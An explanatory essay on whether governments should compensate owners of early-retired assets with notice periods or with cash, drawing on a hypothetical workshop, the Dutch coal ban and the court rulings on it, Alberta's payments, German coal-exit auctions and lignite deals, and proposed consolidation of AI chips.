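# Notice periods versus cash compensation when retiring fast-depreciating assets

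## Two ways to pay an owner whose asset must be retired

Governments have ordered owners to retire coal plants, nuclear reactors, oil wells and billboards that still worked and earned money, and some researchers now propose similar rules for the computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). The owner loses whatever the asset would have earned after the closure date. A government can make up for some of that loss by paying the owner, or by setting a later closure date so the owner can keep earning until then. The two methods can leave the owner equally well off, but different people bear the cost.

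Suppose a small workshop owns a machine that cleans metal parts with a solvent, and the fumes make the neighbours ill. The machine earns $100,000 a year after wages, power and repairs, and will do so for five more years. After that, repairs will cost more than the work brings in. The machine therefore has five years left of its *economic life*, the time for which an asset earns more than it costs to run. This is true even if a mechanic could keep it running for ten years, or the workshop's accountant has already written its value down to zero.

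The machine's *remaining value* is the present value of what it would still earn, after running costs, if no closure rule applied. Those earnings add up to $500,000. Because money that arrives later is worth less today, their present value is about $433,000 at 5% interest, if each year's earnings arrive at the end of the year. The round figures below leave interest out.

Now the city bans the machine. The *notice period* runs from the announcement of the binding closure rule to the date the machine must stop or move. The *stranded value* is the part of the remaining value that the owner has not recovered by that date. The city can cover all or some of it with *cash compensation*, which is money it pays the owner for earnings or value lost because of the rule.

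| Notice period | Owner earns during notice | Stranded value at the deadline | Further exposure to fumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | None |
| Two years | $200,000 | $300,000 | Two years |
| Five years | $500,000 | $0 | Five years |

An owner is about equally well off whether a city retires his asset today and pays him $500,000, retires it in five years and pays nothing, or retires it in two years and pays him $300,000 then. A notice period is *compensation in kind* when lawmakers offer the time itself to make up for the owner's loss, as the Netherlands did when it banned coal-fired power.

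Owners tend to dislike that description, and they have a point. Two years' notice leaves the workshop's owner $200,000 better off than immediate closure would. But he would have earned that money anyway without the ban, and he is still $300,000 worse off than if there were no ban. Whether notice counts as payment therefore depends on what one thinks the owner was entitled to before the rule.

### Who bears the cost

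Cash compensation moves the loss from the owner to the public. The World Bank says coal phase-downs have stalled partly because the costs of closing plants typically fall on governments with little money, which must borrow or pass the bill to taxpayers and electricity customers. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) estimates compensation for coal phase-outs at over $200 billion worldwide, with an uncertainty range of $163 billion to $258 billion. The money usually goes to national and regional governments or to companies, and only a small share goes directly to workers, so even a large budget may not compensate everyone who loses from a closure.

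A government that gives notice without cash spends no public money on compensation. The owner loses whatever value the asset still has when it must close, and people nearby remain exposed to its hazard until then. In Los Angeles, for example, the city council voted on 28 October 2026 to halt new oil drilling and phase out existing production over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Los Angeles approves ban on oil production after years-long fight* (2026). The ordinance covers about 600 active wells and 1,200 idle ones, which operators may not restart. Many of the city's wells are near homes and schools, so residents may live beside working wells for up to 20 more years. The newspaper's earlier article, *Los Angeles tries again to phase out urban oil production* (2026), describes residents' long-standing complaints of respiratory trouble, headaches and throat irritation.

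A government can reduce this exposure by restricting how the owner uses the asset during the notice period. According to Los Angeles City Planning's *Oil and Gas Drilling Ordinance* (2025), a fact sheet on the draft ordinance, operators may not use hydraulic fracturing or acid treatments on their wells during the phase-out, except where a credible threat to health, safety or the environment requires it. Such restrictions lower the hazard but don't end it. They may also lower the owner's earnings, which would make a year of notice worth less to the owner than a year of ordinary operation.

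The most careful comparison of time and money comes from the economics of legal transitions, the study of how governments should treat people who invested under an old rule. Kaplow (2003) argues in *Transition Policy* that, for any reform, some cash payment would give an owner the same relief as a given delay. To a first approximation, the two should then have the same effect on how much people invest and how much risk they carry. But delaying a ban on a hazardous product lets the harmful production continue, while banning it immediately and compensating its makers stops production at once. Kaplow therefore ranks delay below cash when both give the owner equal relief.

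His analysis also contains a practical argument for delay, which is that a common deadline can be set without working out each owner's loss. To pay the workshop cash, an official would have to check the machine's earnings, its repair bills and the five-year estimate, all of which the owner knows better than the city does. Kaplow notes that governments often use delays and phase-ins but rarely pay compensation outside the law of property takings.

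Kaplow doubts that owners should expect relief, whether as notice or cash. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has less reason to avoid building things that may turn out to be harmful, just as a household that expects disaster relief has less reason to avoid a flood plain. This is a serious objection to generous terms, though it is strongest before anyone has invested. It also assumes, as he openly states, that the government makes good rules and that its promises about compensation do not change which rules it makes. Even a government that accepts his argument still has to choose between notice and cash if owners can block a closure unless they receive something.

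### Three purposes of a notice period

A government may set a deadline some years away so that owners can earn back their investment, customers and workers can adjust, or the authorities can prepare. Governments often set one date for all three purposes, which makes it hard to tell whether the date is too late or too early.

Letting the owner earn back the investment has the longest legal history. When American cities rezone an area, many use *amortization*, which lets a business that was lawful under the old zoning stay for a fixed period, from a few months to a few decades, before it must close or move. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *A Taking Without Just Compensation?* (Shank, 2019) explains the theory that amortization avoids this requirement because the owner should recover the value of the business during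 the grace period, leaving the city owing nothing at the end.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), an influential early ruling, a California appeals court upheld a five-year period after weighing the public's gain against the owner's loss. The American Planning Association's *The Elimination of Nonconforming Signs* reprints part of the court's reasoning, which was that the owner has a monopoly while he remains because the zoning keeps new competitors out. If the city bans new solvent machines and lets the old one run, the workshop can perhaps raise its prices, in which case two years of notice will return more than $200,000.

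Most state courts have followed *Gage* where they find the period reasonable, but Pennsylvania's courts treat amortization as unconstitutional however long the period. Indiana's supreme court took the same view in 1983 and overruled itself fifteen years later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Advisory Opinion 162* (2015) found that a city's amortization rule satisfied the Utah statute, but warned that the concept raises "grave concerns" because depriving an owner of an existing property right requires just compensation. These critics compare the owner's position with what it would be without the closure rule, so they see a grace period as reducing the loss but not eliminating it.

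In zoning law, "earn back" usually means recovering the money the owner put in. The City of Los Angeles (2023) took this approach in its oil-well study, asking when each well had recovered its investment and a market return. An asset's remaining value, however, is everything it could still earn. If the workshop paid $600,000 for its machine and has already recovered $500,000, one more year completes the recovery but leaves $400,000 of remaining value unearned.

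Los Angeles City Planning says that the 20 years in the city's oil phaseout law exist to let operators recoup their capital. The city's contractors found that several drill sites, including one in Wilmington with more than 230 wells, could recoup their costs within five years, while others would need longer, according to LAist's *LA city repeals oil phaseout law*. For a site that breaks even in year five, the other fifteen years are profit. Oil companies still call the ordinance an illegal taking. Both claims can be true, because an owner can recover the whole investment and still lose years of expected income.

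Adjustment also affects people other than the owner. The workshop's customers need another way to clean their parts, and its employees need other work. Shavell (2024) argues that existing assets should sometimes be allowed to continue under the old rule, because people who complied with it have made arrangements that are expensive to change, and the new rule's benefit is only what it adds to the old one's. To allow for adjustment, a notice period needs to last only until the customers have found another supplier and the employees have found jobs, even if the machine could still earn money after that.

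The authorities may also need a separate period to write permits, hire inspectors, locate the assets or build somewhere to put them. A recent American rule on AI chips appears to allow time of this kind. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it will require licences for advanced chips that exporters send to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days, and existing operators then have another 90 days to obtain licences. It does not order anyone to close, but the half-year total looks like an allowance for checking customers and processing applications, and has no obvious connection to how long a chip earns money.

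The three purposes also differ in how far money can replace time. A cheque for $500,000 can settle the workshop owner's loss on the first day and help the employees if some of it reaches them, but customers still need their parts cleaned, and the inspectorate still needs time to hire inspectors. Time that a government takes to prepare also compensates the owner, because the asset keeps earning in the meantime. Six months of earnings is a minor benefit if the asset will last thirty years, but it may cover a large part of the owner's potential loss if the asset has only two years left.

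### AI accelerators and the question of short-lived assets

An *AI accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the calculations AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Analysts often measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Data centres run these chips in large numbers for training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its results improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also counts later rounds of adjustment, such as fine-tuning, as training. Inference uses a model whose parameters stay fixed, for example to answer a question or write software. The same accelerators can often do both, so owning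 a chip does not determine how it is used. *Frontier compute* means clusters of accelerators large enough to train or improve the most capable models.

AI chips can switch between tasks, so a government worried about dangerous training may want to monitor them without destroying them. *Consolidation* means moving chips into declared facilities where inspectors can monitor their use, or placing an existing data centre under such monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours centralizing chips because fewer countries and operators would then have to take part in verification. It suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for small owners, such as universities, that place their chips in large data centres. An owner who consolidates may keep the chips and much of their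 income, and can therefore lose far less than the workshop. An owner who must switch the chips off, or who cannot find space in a declared facility, is in the same position as the workshop.

A given notice period lets an owner keep a larger share of an asset's remaining value when the asset has fewer years of earnings left. Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years and becomes subject to a new rule after the first year. A five-year delay would let its owner keep five of the remaining twenty-nine years of earnings, or about a sixth. The same delay would let the workshop keep all of its machine's remaining value. Accelerators are more like the machine than the thirty-year investment because they earn most of their value within a few years, and their earnings may also come early. If the machine earned $250,000 of its $500,000 in the first year, one year's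 notice would let the workshop keep half the remaining value instead of a fifth.

A short asset life makes notice a better substitute for money from the owner's perspective, because a brief delay replaces a large payment. But it may also make notice more dangerous for the public. The *security cost* of notice is the expected harm from leaving frontier compute running, unmonitored or only partly monitored, until the deadline. A new cluster could be most useful for training a dangerous model in the same months that it earns the most. Whether a short life makes notice a better or worse substitute overall therefore depends on how much harm each extra month could do compared with the cash it would save.

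## Notice as payment in kind in the Dutch coal ban

When the Dutch law against burning coal for electricity took effect on 20 December 2019, the country had five coal-fired power plants. The Hemweg plant had to stop using coal by 1 January 2020, and its operator received €52.5 million. The government gave the other four plants time instead of cash. They had five or ten years to stop using coal, and their owners received no money for the ban.

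| Plant (operator) | Last date for coal | Time after the law took effect | Payment for the ban | Payment for the 2022 emissions cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg | 1 January 2020 | 12 days | €52.5 million | Already off coal |
| Amer (RWE) | 1 January 2025 | 5 years | None | Not affected |
| Eemshaven (RWE) | 1 January 2030 | 10 years | None | €331.8 million |
| MPP3 (Uniper) | 1 January 2030 | 10 years | None | €165.3 million |
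| Power Plant Rotterdam (Onyx) | 1 January 2030 | 10 years | None | Claim refused |

The deadline depended on how efficiently each plant turned fuel into electricity. Hemweg was inefficient, and the government needed to cut emissions quickly. In a case brought by the climate group Urgenda, Dutch courts had ordered the state to bring greenhouse gas emissions 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Tjepkema, van Emmerik and van Drunen (2024) explain in *Evaluatie van de besluitvorming inzake de nadeelcompensatie*, a Radboud University evaluation, that the legislature expected closing Hemweg to be enough to meet that target. The other plants were to help reach a 49% cut by 2030. The cabinet had already decided in June 2019 to close Hemweg, so the operator had about six months' warning in practice. The operator received money because it had no transition period.

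### Time in place of money

During the debate on the bill, the minister of economic affairs and climate told parliament that the transition periods also gave owners "compensation in kind", which was important because the bill offered them no financial compensation. The appeal court in The Hague later quoted these remarks in its judgment on Uniper's plant (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). The minister had added the condition that owners have another way to run their plants, since without one the bill would become a closure law and, in a sense, an expropriation.

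The government argued in its written explanation of the bill that owners of the newer plants could use the ten years to limit their losses. It also relied on the polluter-pays principle, and pointed out that an owner who closed a plant would still have valuable land near a port. It allowed for extra payments if the transition periods were not enough.

The government had estimated in 2005 that a coal plant built at that time would last until about 2050. If MPP3 would have earned the same amount every year until then, the notice period let Uniper keep ten of the thirty remaining years of earnings. At a 5% discount rate, those ten years account for about half of the plant's remaining value, and the other half would be stranded. The real share depends on decades of coal, carbon and electricity prices. If coal plants stop making money in the early 2030s, ten years' notice let Uniper keep nearly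 all of the remaining value.

Uniper and the state agreed in court that the legislature chose 2030 because a later ban would have come too late for the state's climate obligations. The legislature therefore gave the owners as much time as the climate targets allowed, and did not calculate the ten years to cover a particular share of their loss.

### The price of taking time back

Within months, the government moved to restrict coal burning during the notice period. The Dutch environmental assessment agency had calculated in December 2019 that the country needed to cut another 9 to 11 megatonnes of carbon dioxide to comply with the Urgenda ruling. In April 2020 the cabinet announced that coal plants would have to make 6 to 8 megatonnes of these cuts. From 1 January 2022, an amendment to the coal law limited each plant's yearly emissions from coal to 35% of what it could emit at full capacity.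 In practice the cap affected three plants, because Amer already burned mostly biomass, such as wood.

This time the legislature offered cash. As Tjepkema and colleagues recount, it thought owners should have foreseen the ban itself, since earlier governments had long signalled that coal emissions must fall. But they could not have foreseen that the state would so soon restrict the set period the 2019 law had given them to earn back part of their investment and convert their plants. The legislature called the cap an extra interference with their property, beyond normal business risk.

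Members of parliament objected that politicians had discussed cutting carbon emissions for decades, so the owners should bear this loss too. The legislature had some trouble answering them because it had also said that owners should expect additional measures if the country was missing its targets, which is what happened. The government answered that owners could expect further measures at some point, but not one that took effect at such short notice.

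Under Dutch compensation law, how much of a half-expected loss an owner bears depends on how specifically he could have foreseen it. If the solvent workshop's owner could have known of a published plan to ban his machine before he bought it, he would generally bear the whole loss. He would usually bear part of it if he could have known only that rules on fumes tend to tighten. A business may, for example, have to absorb losses up to 15% of its average turnover before it can claim the rest. The coal plants faced no such deduction, because the minister treated the entire loss from the cap as unforeseeable.

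Officials then had to put a price on the lost production. The formula was:

compensation = present value of (expected net cash flow without the cap − expected net cash flow with the cap)

Net cash flow meant the expected gross margin minus operating costs, corporation tax and investment. Officials estimated the margin from forward prices, which are prices agreed now for electricity delivered later. They used the prices on 21 December 2021, the day before the compensation decree took effect, with a ten-day average as a safeguard against unusual values.

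Dutch authorities normally compare actual profits with those of the three or five years before the measure. Tjepkema and colleagues knew of no clear precedent for using forward prices instead, but found the method acceptable. The government feared that later market prices would reflect the cap, and that owners could schedule maintenance to make their losses look larger. It added a yearly check on whether the cap had actually restricted each plant.

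The government withdrew the cap on 20 June 2022, after less than six months, when Russia's war in Ukraine raised fears of a gas shortage. The three owners had asked for about €1.9 billion, most of it for 2022. RWE received €331.8 million for Eemshaven and Uniper €165.3 million for MPP3, both including interest, while Onyx received nothing. Excluding interest, the two payments together came to about €2.8 million for each day of the cap.

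Together they received more than nine times what Hemweg's operator got for giving up coal permanently. The comparison is rough because the plants differed in efficiency and remaining life. The date of the valuation also mattered. Electricity prices were very high in December 2021, and some members of parliament said they could not morally justify the payments while coal plants were making large profits. The minister replied that it would be improper to ask an owner who had suffered a loss to give up compensation for it.

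This is an awkward precedent for a government that compensates owners with notice instead of cash. If it later shortens the notice period by a month, it may have to pay whatever the asset can earn in a month by then.

### What the owners claimed

RWE and Uniper also wanted compensation for the ban itself. SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* puts RWE's claim at €1.4 billion and Uniper's at €1 billion. For comparison, MPP3 cost about €1.6 billion to build. RWE put its Amer loss at €62 million, though on appeal it asked for a separate procedure to set the amount. Neither company disputed the state's right to ban coal, only its right to do so without adequate payment. At a hearing in June 2022, the Dutch state (2022) said the question was whether society must buy off polluters when the state finally forces them to cut their emissions.

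RWE and Uniper had also begun arbitration against the Netherlands under an investment treaty. According to GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022), Uniper was to drop the arbitration as a condition of its bailout. In the Dutch courts, the central issue was the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Under that right, a state that interferes with someone's property must strike a *fair balance* between the public interest and the owner's, and may not leave the owner with an individual and excessive burden. How much it must pay depends first on the kind of interference. A state that takes the property must normally pay compensation, but if it only regulates how the owner uses the property, the lack of payment is one factor among several in deciding whether the balance is fair.

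The district court in The Hague rejected the claims on 30 November 2022. A government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, quotes part of the court's reasoning. The court expected a company, especially one in an international group, to follow national and international developments that could lead to government action against its business. It expected the company to be extra alert if society was already debating whether its activity was acceptable.

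The companies appealed, and the appeal court heard the cases on MPP3, Amer and Eemshaven together in January 2025. On 24 June 2025 it ruled against Uniper over MPP3 and against RWE over Amer. The Amer judgment, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), follows the same steps as the MPP3 judgment, but the transition period meant something different for each plant because their positions were so different.

### Regulation or expropriation

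Uniper argued that the ban amounted to expropriation. It said it could technically convert MPP3 to biomass or another fuel, but not at a profit, so the plant would have to close in 2030 and become worthless. It also could not put the land to another use, because the lease allowed only a coal or biomass plant and related activities.

The judges applied a test the Dutch Supreme Court had used in a 2016 case about a ban on fur farming. Under this test, a measure that ends a business is not expropriation if the owner keeps any economic interest in its assets or any meaningful use for them. The law banned coal but did not order any plant to close. Uniper had written in its sustainability report for 2022 that its coal sites had good locations and useful infrastructure, and it had plans to make hydrogen nearby. The court therefore found it too uncertain whether MPP3 would have to close.

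This uncertainty counted against Uniper, which had the burden of proof. Any owner who sues during a notice period faces this difficulty, because they have to prove a loss that is still years away.

The court added that even if MPP3 closed, Uniper would still hold a lease of about 79 years on attractive industrial land. It had recently built a large energy storage system on a neighbouring plot, and the port authority would probably agree to change the terms of the lease. The court therefore concluded that the ban was regulation. The minister's remark that a closure law would be a kind of expropriation did not change this, because nothing suggested it was based on a legal assessment of all the circumstances.

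Amer ran entirely on biomass by 2025, but RWE expected the plant's biomass subsidy to end in 2027. RWE argued that only coal could keep the plant profitable after that, and that the ban had ruled out coal. Gerechtshof Den Haag replied that if Amer did close in 2027, the main cause would be the end of the subsidy.

### How serious the loss was

After deciding that the ban was regulation, the court assessed how severely it affected Uniper. For MPP3, it assumed the worst case, in which no other use was profitable and the plant had to close, and considered that this would be a very serious interference. The state had argued that Uniper would lose nothing because burning coal would no longer be profitable after 2030. The court did not accept this because coal prices and the price of future emission permits had fallen well below the state's figures, and MPP3 still ran mostly on coal.

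Amer stood to be closed far less prematurely. It opened in 1993 and its technical life would end in 2033, so even a closure in 2027 would shorten that life by only about six years. The court rated this interference as moderate at most.

### What the owners could have foreseen

The most important question was what each company should have known when it invested. In April 2009, Uniper made its final decision to build MPP3. RWE acquired Amer that autumn when it bought the energy company Essent.

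Both sides could cite the government's earlier statements. In 2003 the minister of economic affairs wrote that anyone thinking of building a coal plant must be certain that it could still run fifteen years later. A year later, the minister supported a new coal plant as long as it met environmental rules. But the government warned in its 2005 energy report that a plant built then would have to stop emitting carbon dioxide by around 2050, and that owners might face a decision on carbon capture within ten years of opening. In 2007 the environment minister told parliament that coal emissions would eventually become incompatible with the country's climate goals. She wanted to make carbon capture compulsory within about ten years, and said that companies building coal plants should include it in their financial forecasts.

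Uniper's predecessor, E.ON, seemed to understand this. It wrote to the city of Rotterdam in 2008 that it expected to capture carbon at full scale at the new plant, MPP3, by 2020, provided that the infrastructure was ready and the European emissions trading system recognized captured carbon. Full-scale capture never happened at the plant.

Uniper conceded that it might have foreseen more regulation, but said it could not have foreseen a complete ban. It also argued that the state had encouraged it to build the plant to secure a reliable and affordable electricity supply. The court found it enough that the government had made deep emission cuts a condition for new coal plants, whether or not Uniper could foresee this particular ban. If carbon capture failed for whatever reason, a large professional investor should have expected the state to seek the same cuts in another way. Uniper also could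 not rely on its permit having no end date, because the permit referred to tighter carbon limits in future.

The court found support in a European case about an Irish mussel company. Ireland had temporarily closed a harbour to mussel fishing after the European Commission took legal action over environmental rules. The company couldn't have known exactly what the consequences would be, but it had bought a new boat when there was already a visible risk of interruption. The European Court of Human Rights counted that purchase against the company.

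Unlike a ban on coal, a duty to capture carbon lets an owner who can afford the equipment keep burning coal. The difference was smaller for MPP3, because Uniper itself said that carbon capture was unprofitable. A strict capture rule might well have stopped the plant from burning coal anyway.

### The start date and the effect on emissions

The judges considered the transition period only after foreseeability, and it mattered less than the minister's phrase suggests. For MPP3, Gerechtshof Den Haag gave "some weight" to the fact that the state had allowed the longest period compatible with its climate obligations. The judges wrote that Uniper could profit from its investment without restriction during those years. The emissions cap had in fact interrupted this in 2022, and the state had paid for the interruption. But the judges said the main issue remained a ban about fifteen years after the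 plant opened, and ten years of notice did not resolve it.

The period counted more clearly in the state's favour for Amer, though for a different reason. The plant already ran on about 80% biomass in December 2019, and five years were enough to complete the switch. The court treated those years as time to adjust and did not ask how much RWE had earned from coal during them.

The companies also argued that the ban would achieve less than it seemed to, because foreign plants could replace the lost electricity and emit carbon, and other companies in the European emissions trading system could use the permits that Dutch coal plants no longer needed. The judges accepted that these effects might reduce the benefit, but thought the state had wide discretion over climate measures. In Amer's case, they considered six years without coal emissions a meaningful gain.

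The foreseeable risk outweighed the possible loss in both cases. Uniper and RWE had invested despite the warnings, so the consequences, however drastic, were part of their normal business risk.

### Whether the notice period paid for the loss

The legislature treated time and money as substitutes. It paid Hemweg's operator because the plant had no transition period, and it paid for the cap because the cap made the transition period less valuable. The government thought coal plant owners in general should have foreseen the ban, so foreseeability alone cannot explain the Hemweg payment.

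The courts' reasoning doesn't depend on such an exchange. The appeal judges never estimated how much Uniper would earn by 2030, or how much of the remaining value those earnings would recover. They assumed that Uniper might suffer a very serious loss and held that the company should bear it. The possible other uses of the site helped to show that the ban was not expropriation, but the final balance did not require MPP3 to be profitable after coal. The risk that Uniper had accepted in 2009 mattered most. The case does not establish that ten years' notice repaid the owner, or that the state could have banned coal overnight without paying. Hemweg suggests that the government itself saw immediate closure differently.

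The owners' best reply is that the three plants with a 2030 deadline were relatively new. Eemshaven and MPP3 both opened in the mid-2010s. A coal plant can run for about forty years, as Amer's technical life from 1993 to 2033 shows. If MPP3 lasted that long from its official opening in 2016, it would run until 2056. The law would then take away 26 of its 40 years, and the notice period would cover only ten of the 36 years that remained in 2020.

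This is a strong argument against calling the notice period full compensation, but a weaker argument that the state owed the rest. A plant may physically last until 2056 but stop covering its costs much earlier, and an investor who took the warnings of 2005 and 2007 seriously would have asked whether the plant could pay for itself by about 2030. Kaplow's objection to relief also applies, since a promise of full compensation would have made MPP3 a safer investment in 2009.

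But the state had wanted new coal plants too, and had told investors it would provide a stable regulatory climate. If it leaves them with the whole loss when its priorities change, the next company it asks to build something may demand more money for the risk. This history did not persuade the court, because the state had from early on encouraged the plants subject to a climate condition. I find that convincing for an investor deciding in 2009, after the warnings had become specific, but less so for one deciding in 2004.

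A government that counts on other uses for a plant to soften its closure may also have to pay for the conversion. RWE converted Amer with €2.3 billion in state support, about 37 times the loss it claimed from the coal ban. The support was not compensation for the ban, and much of the conversion happened before the ban, but the support helps explain how five years' notice without compensation could be enough for Amer. Eemshaven may also have a future after coal. CE Delft's *Alternatieven voor de Eemshavencentrale* (2025) reports that RWE is considering woody biomass with carbon capture there after 2030. The report also examines hydrogen, iron powder and heat storage.

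The judges' emphasis on the date of investment could matter even more for short-lived assets. Uniper committed in 2009 to a plant that might run for decades, so the court had to consider how clear the government's warnings had been twenty years before the ban would take effect. If owners replace their AI chips every few years, they could have bought most of the chips in use at a deadline after a recent and specific warning. Under the Dutch reasoning, those owners would have a weak claim to cash, even if their notice period was short.

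## What governments paid for the years they took away from coal plants

The Dutch government paid nothing for the years its coal plants would lose after 2030. The Canadian province of Alberta and the German government also gave most owners years of notice, but paid cash for some of the years that the notice did not cover. Alberta calculated its payments starting from what the owners had invested. Germany held auctions for one kind of coal plant and negotiated payments for the other. It then had to show the European Commission that its largest negotiated payment was no more than the owner would lose.

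### Alberta's payment for unused investment

In November 2016, Alberta agreed with three power companies, TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, that they would stop emitting carbon from coal by 31 December 2030. The province had eighteen coal units, each a boiler and generator that can run separately from the rest of its plant. Twelve were due to close or convert to another fuel before 2030 anyway, and their owners received no compensation for them. The other six would have run longer, according to Mining Weekly's *Alberta to pay coal power producers C$1.1bn to transition away from coal*. For these six, the owners got fourteen years' notice and a combined C$97 million or so a year until 2030.

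The size of the payment depended on a unit's *book value*, which is what the owner spent on it minus the depreciation recorded so far, and on the share of its life that fell after 2030. In its simplest form the calculation is:

payment = book value × (years lost after 2030 ÷ years the unit had left)

A hypothetical unit had a book value of C$600 million at the end of 2016 and could have run until the end of 2056. It loses 26 of its 40 remaining years, so the payment is 26/40 of its book value, or C$390 million. If the province spreads this over 14 yearly instalments and adds 3% interest, the owner receives about C$34.5 million a year, or C$483 million in total.

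Interest also explains why two totals circulate for the Alberta agreements. *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta* (Capkun, 2016) gives C$1.1 billion in 2016 dollars, while fourteen payments of C$97 million add up to C$1.36 billion. Discounted at about 3% a year, those payments were worth C$1.1 billion at the end of 2016, so both totals can describe the same payments.

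More than half of Alberta's compensation went to Capital Power, which receives C$52.4 million a year. Lock's *Capital Power reaches agreement with the Government of Alberta* labels this amount as US dollars, although the province's total is in Canadian dollars. In return, the company promised to stay in Alberta's electricity market and support the communities around its plants through 2030. The province funded the payments from its price on industrial carbon emissions, so other polluters covered much of what taxpayers would otherwise have paid.

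Book value is easy to check and doesn't require forecasting the price of electricity in 2045, but it can be far from the remaining value. The solvent workshop, for example, still has $100,000 of its investment to recover. If the city gives it two years' notice out of a possible five, Alberta's formula yields three-fifths of $100,000, or $60,000, while the stranded value is $300,000. The formula can also err in the owner's favour. A coal unit that would have stopped making money in 2031 still has a book value in 2016, so its owner is paid for 26 lost years that were worth nothing. All three Alberta companies later sped up the conversion of coal units to natural gas, so some of the equipment they were compensated for could keep earning money.

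### Germany's auctions for hard coal

In July 2020, Germany passed its coal exit law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Reduzierung und zur Beendigung der Kohleverstromung* (2020), which set the end of 2038 as the last date for burning coal to make electricity. The law treats hard coal and lignite differently. Power plants can import hard coal from as far away as Australia. *Lignite* is a soft brown coal that gives so little heat for its weight that hardly anyone moves it far, so its power plants stand next to the mines. As passed, the law allowed 15 gigawatts of capacity for each fuel on the market at the end of 2022, and 8 gigawatts for hard coal and 9 for lignite in April 2030.

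The owner of a hard-coal plant could offer to close it for a price per megawatt of capacity. If owners offered more capacity than the government wanted to close, the federal network regulator divided each price by the plant's average yearly carbon emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first. An owner could therefore ask twice the price for a plant that emitted twice as much per megawatt, and the offer would rank equally.

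German law capped the closure payment at €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender*, and the cap fell in later auctions. After the auctions, the government orders the remaining plants to close. It issues each order 31 months before the target date, and the owner is not entitled to the closure payment, though the law has a separate clause for hardship cases.

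This combination lowers the amount an owner will accept. Suppose the city will ban the solvent machine in three years without paying, but offers cash for closing it today. The workshop's owner will compare the offer with the $300,000 he could earn in those three years instead of the full $500,000. If he expects a lower offer next year, he has another reason to accept now. Officials also don't have to work out each owner's loss, the difficulty Kaplow raised, because each owner names his own price.

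This works only if there are more sellers than the government needs, as there were in the first auction. The government wanted to close 4,000 megawatts and received offers for considerably more, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). The regulator accepted eleven bids covering 4,788 megawatts, at an average price well below the cap.

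Hard-coal owners and their allies thought the arrangement was unfair. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, rejected the draft terms in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/18472*. It objected to the caps and to how quickly they fell. It asked the government to drop unpaid closures from 2024 and to stop treating hard coal systematically worse than lignite. An association of local utilities raised a similar complaint about plans to cancel the 2027 auction, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European Commission greenlights German hard coal exit tenders*.

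### Negotiated dates for lignite

Germany had practical reasons for not auctioning the lignite plants. In the Rhineland, RWE owned the mines and all the larger plants they supplied, so closing a plant affected how much coal the neighboring mine should dig, and mine plans take years to change. RWE and a second company, LEAG, together controlled 90% of the country's lignite capacity, leaving too few bidders for a competitive auction. The government therefore negotiated a closing date for each unit and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, or €4.35 billion in all.

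Two other owners, Saale Energie and EnBW, received nothing because they had already planned to close their lignite units by the dates in the law. EnBW's unit at the Lippendorf plant will close on the last day of 2035, the same day as LEAG's unit there, which is covered by LEAG's payment. As in Alberta, compensation depended heavily on what the owner would have done without the rule.

Both payments needed approval from the European Commission, which polices *state aid*, meaning government support that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. If German law already required the government to compensate RWE, the payment would settle a debt and give RWE no such advantage. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) concludes that Germany owed RWE nothing.

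The Commission gave notice a larger role than the Dutch appeal court did. It read German property law as requiring a government to consider transition periods before money, with cash as a last resort for owners who still carry an exceptional burden. Most of RWE's units opened between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and RWE would have written off fourteen of its sixteen installations by their closing dates. The remaining two, Neurath F and G, opened in 2012 and had seven and a half years' notice when Germany moved their closure to 2030. The Commission found it plausible that this notice was enough compensation by itself.

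It relied partly on a 2009 ruling by Germany's highest administrative court. A poultry farmer had expected his investment to pay off after 15 to 20 years, but stricter rules on the welfare of laying hens were introduced before then. The court held that he had no right to stay under the old rules until he had recovered his costs, and that a sufficient transition period supported this conclusion.

So Germany paid €2.6 billion that, in the Commission's view, it did not owe. In return, the operators gave up their right to challenge the compensation, which mattered because RWE had put its total damage at €8.7 billion. Germany had also recently had to compensate the owners of its nuclear plants, and Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* argues that the Commission gave this too little weight when it opened its investigation. A government that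 fears losing in court may sensibly pay more than it thinks it owes. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) describes the €2.6 billion as compensation for the "significant financial burdens" of the law, not as the price of a settlement.

### Testing whether the lignite plants would have made money

The European Commission classed the payment as state aid, which it could approve only if the amount did not exceed what RWE lost. When Germany first calculated that loss, it counted profits far into the future, in some cases until 2061, and assumed that plants could run for up to 70 years. It used price projections from 2018, although the price of carbon permits had since risen. It also included only the mining costs that vary with output, which made lignite look cheaper to burn than it was. The Commission doubted each of these choices and opened a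 formal investigation in March 2021.

In December 2022 Germany submitted a much shorter calculation. It covered nine units that had closed or would close by March 2025, and estimated what each would have earned if it had stayed open for up to three more years. For each unit, the consultants worked out:

lost profit = present value of (electricity sales − carbon permits − mining costs − costs of running the plant)

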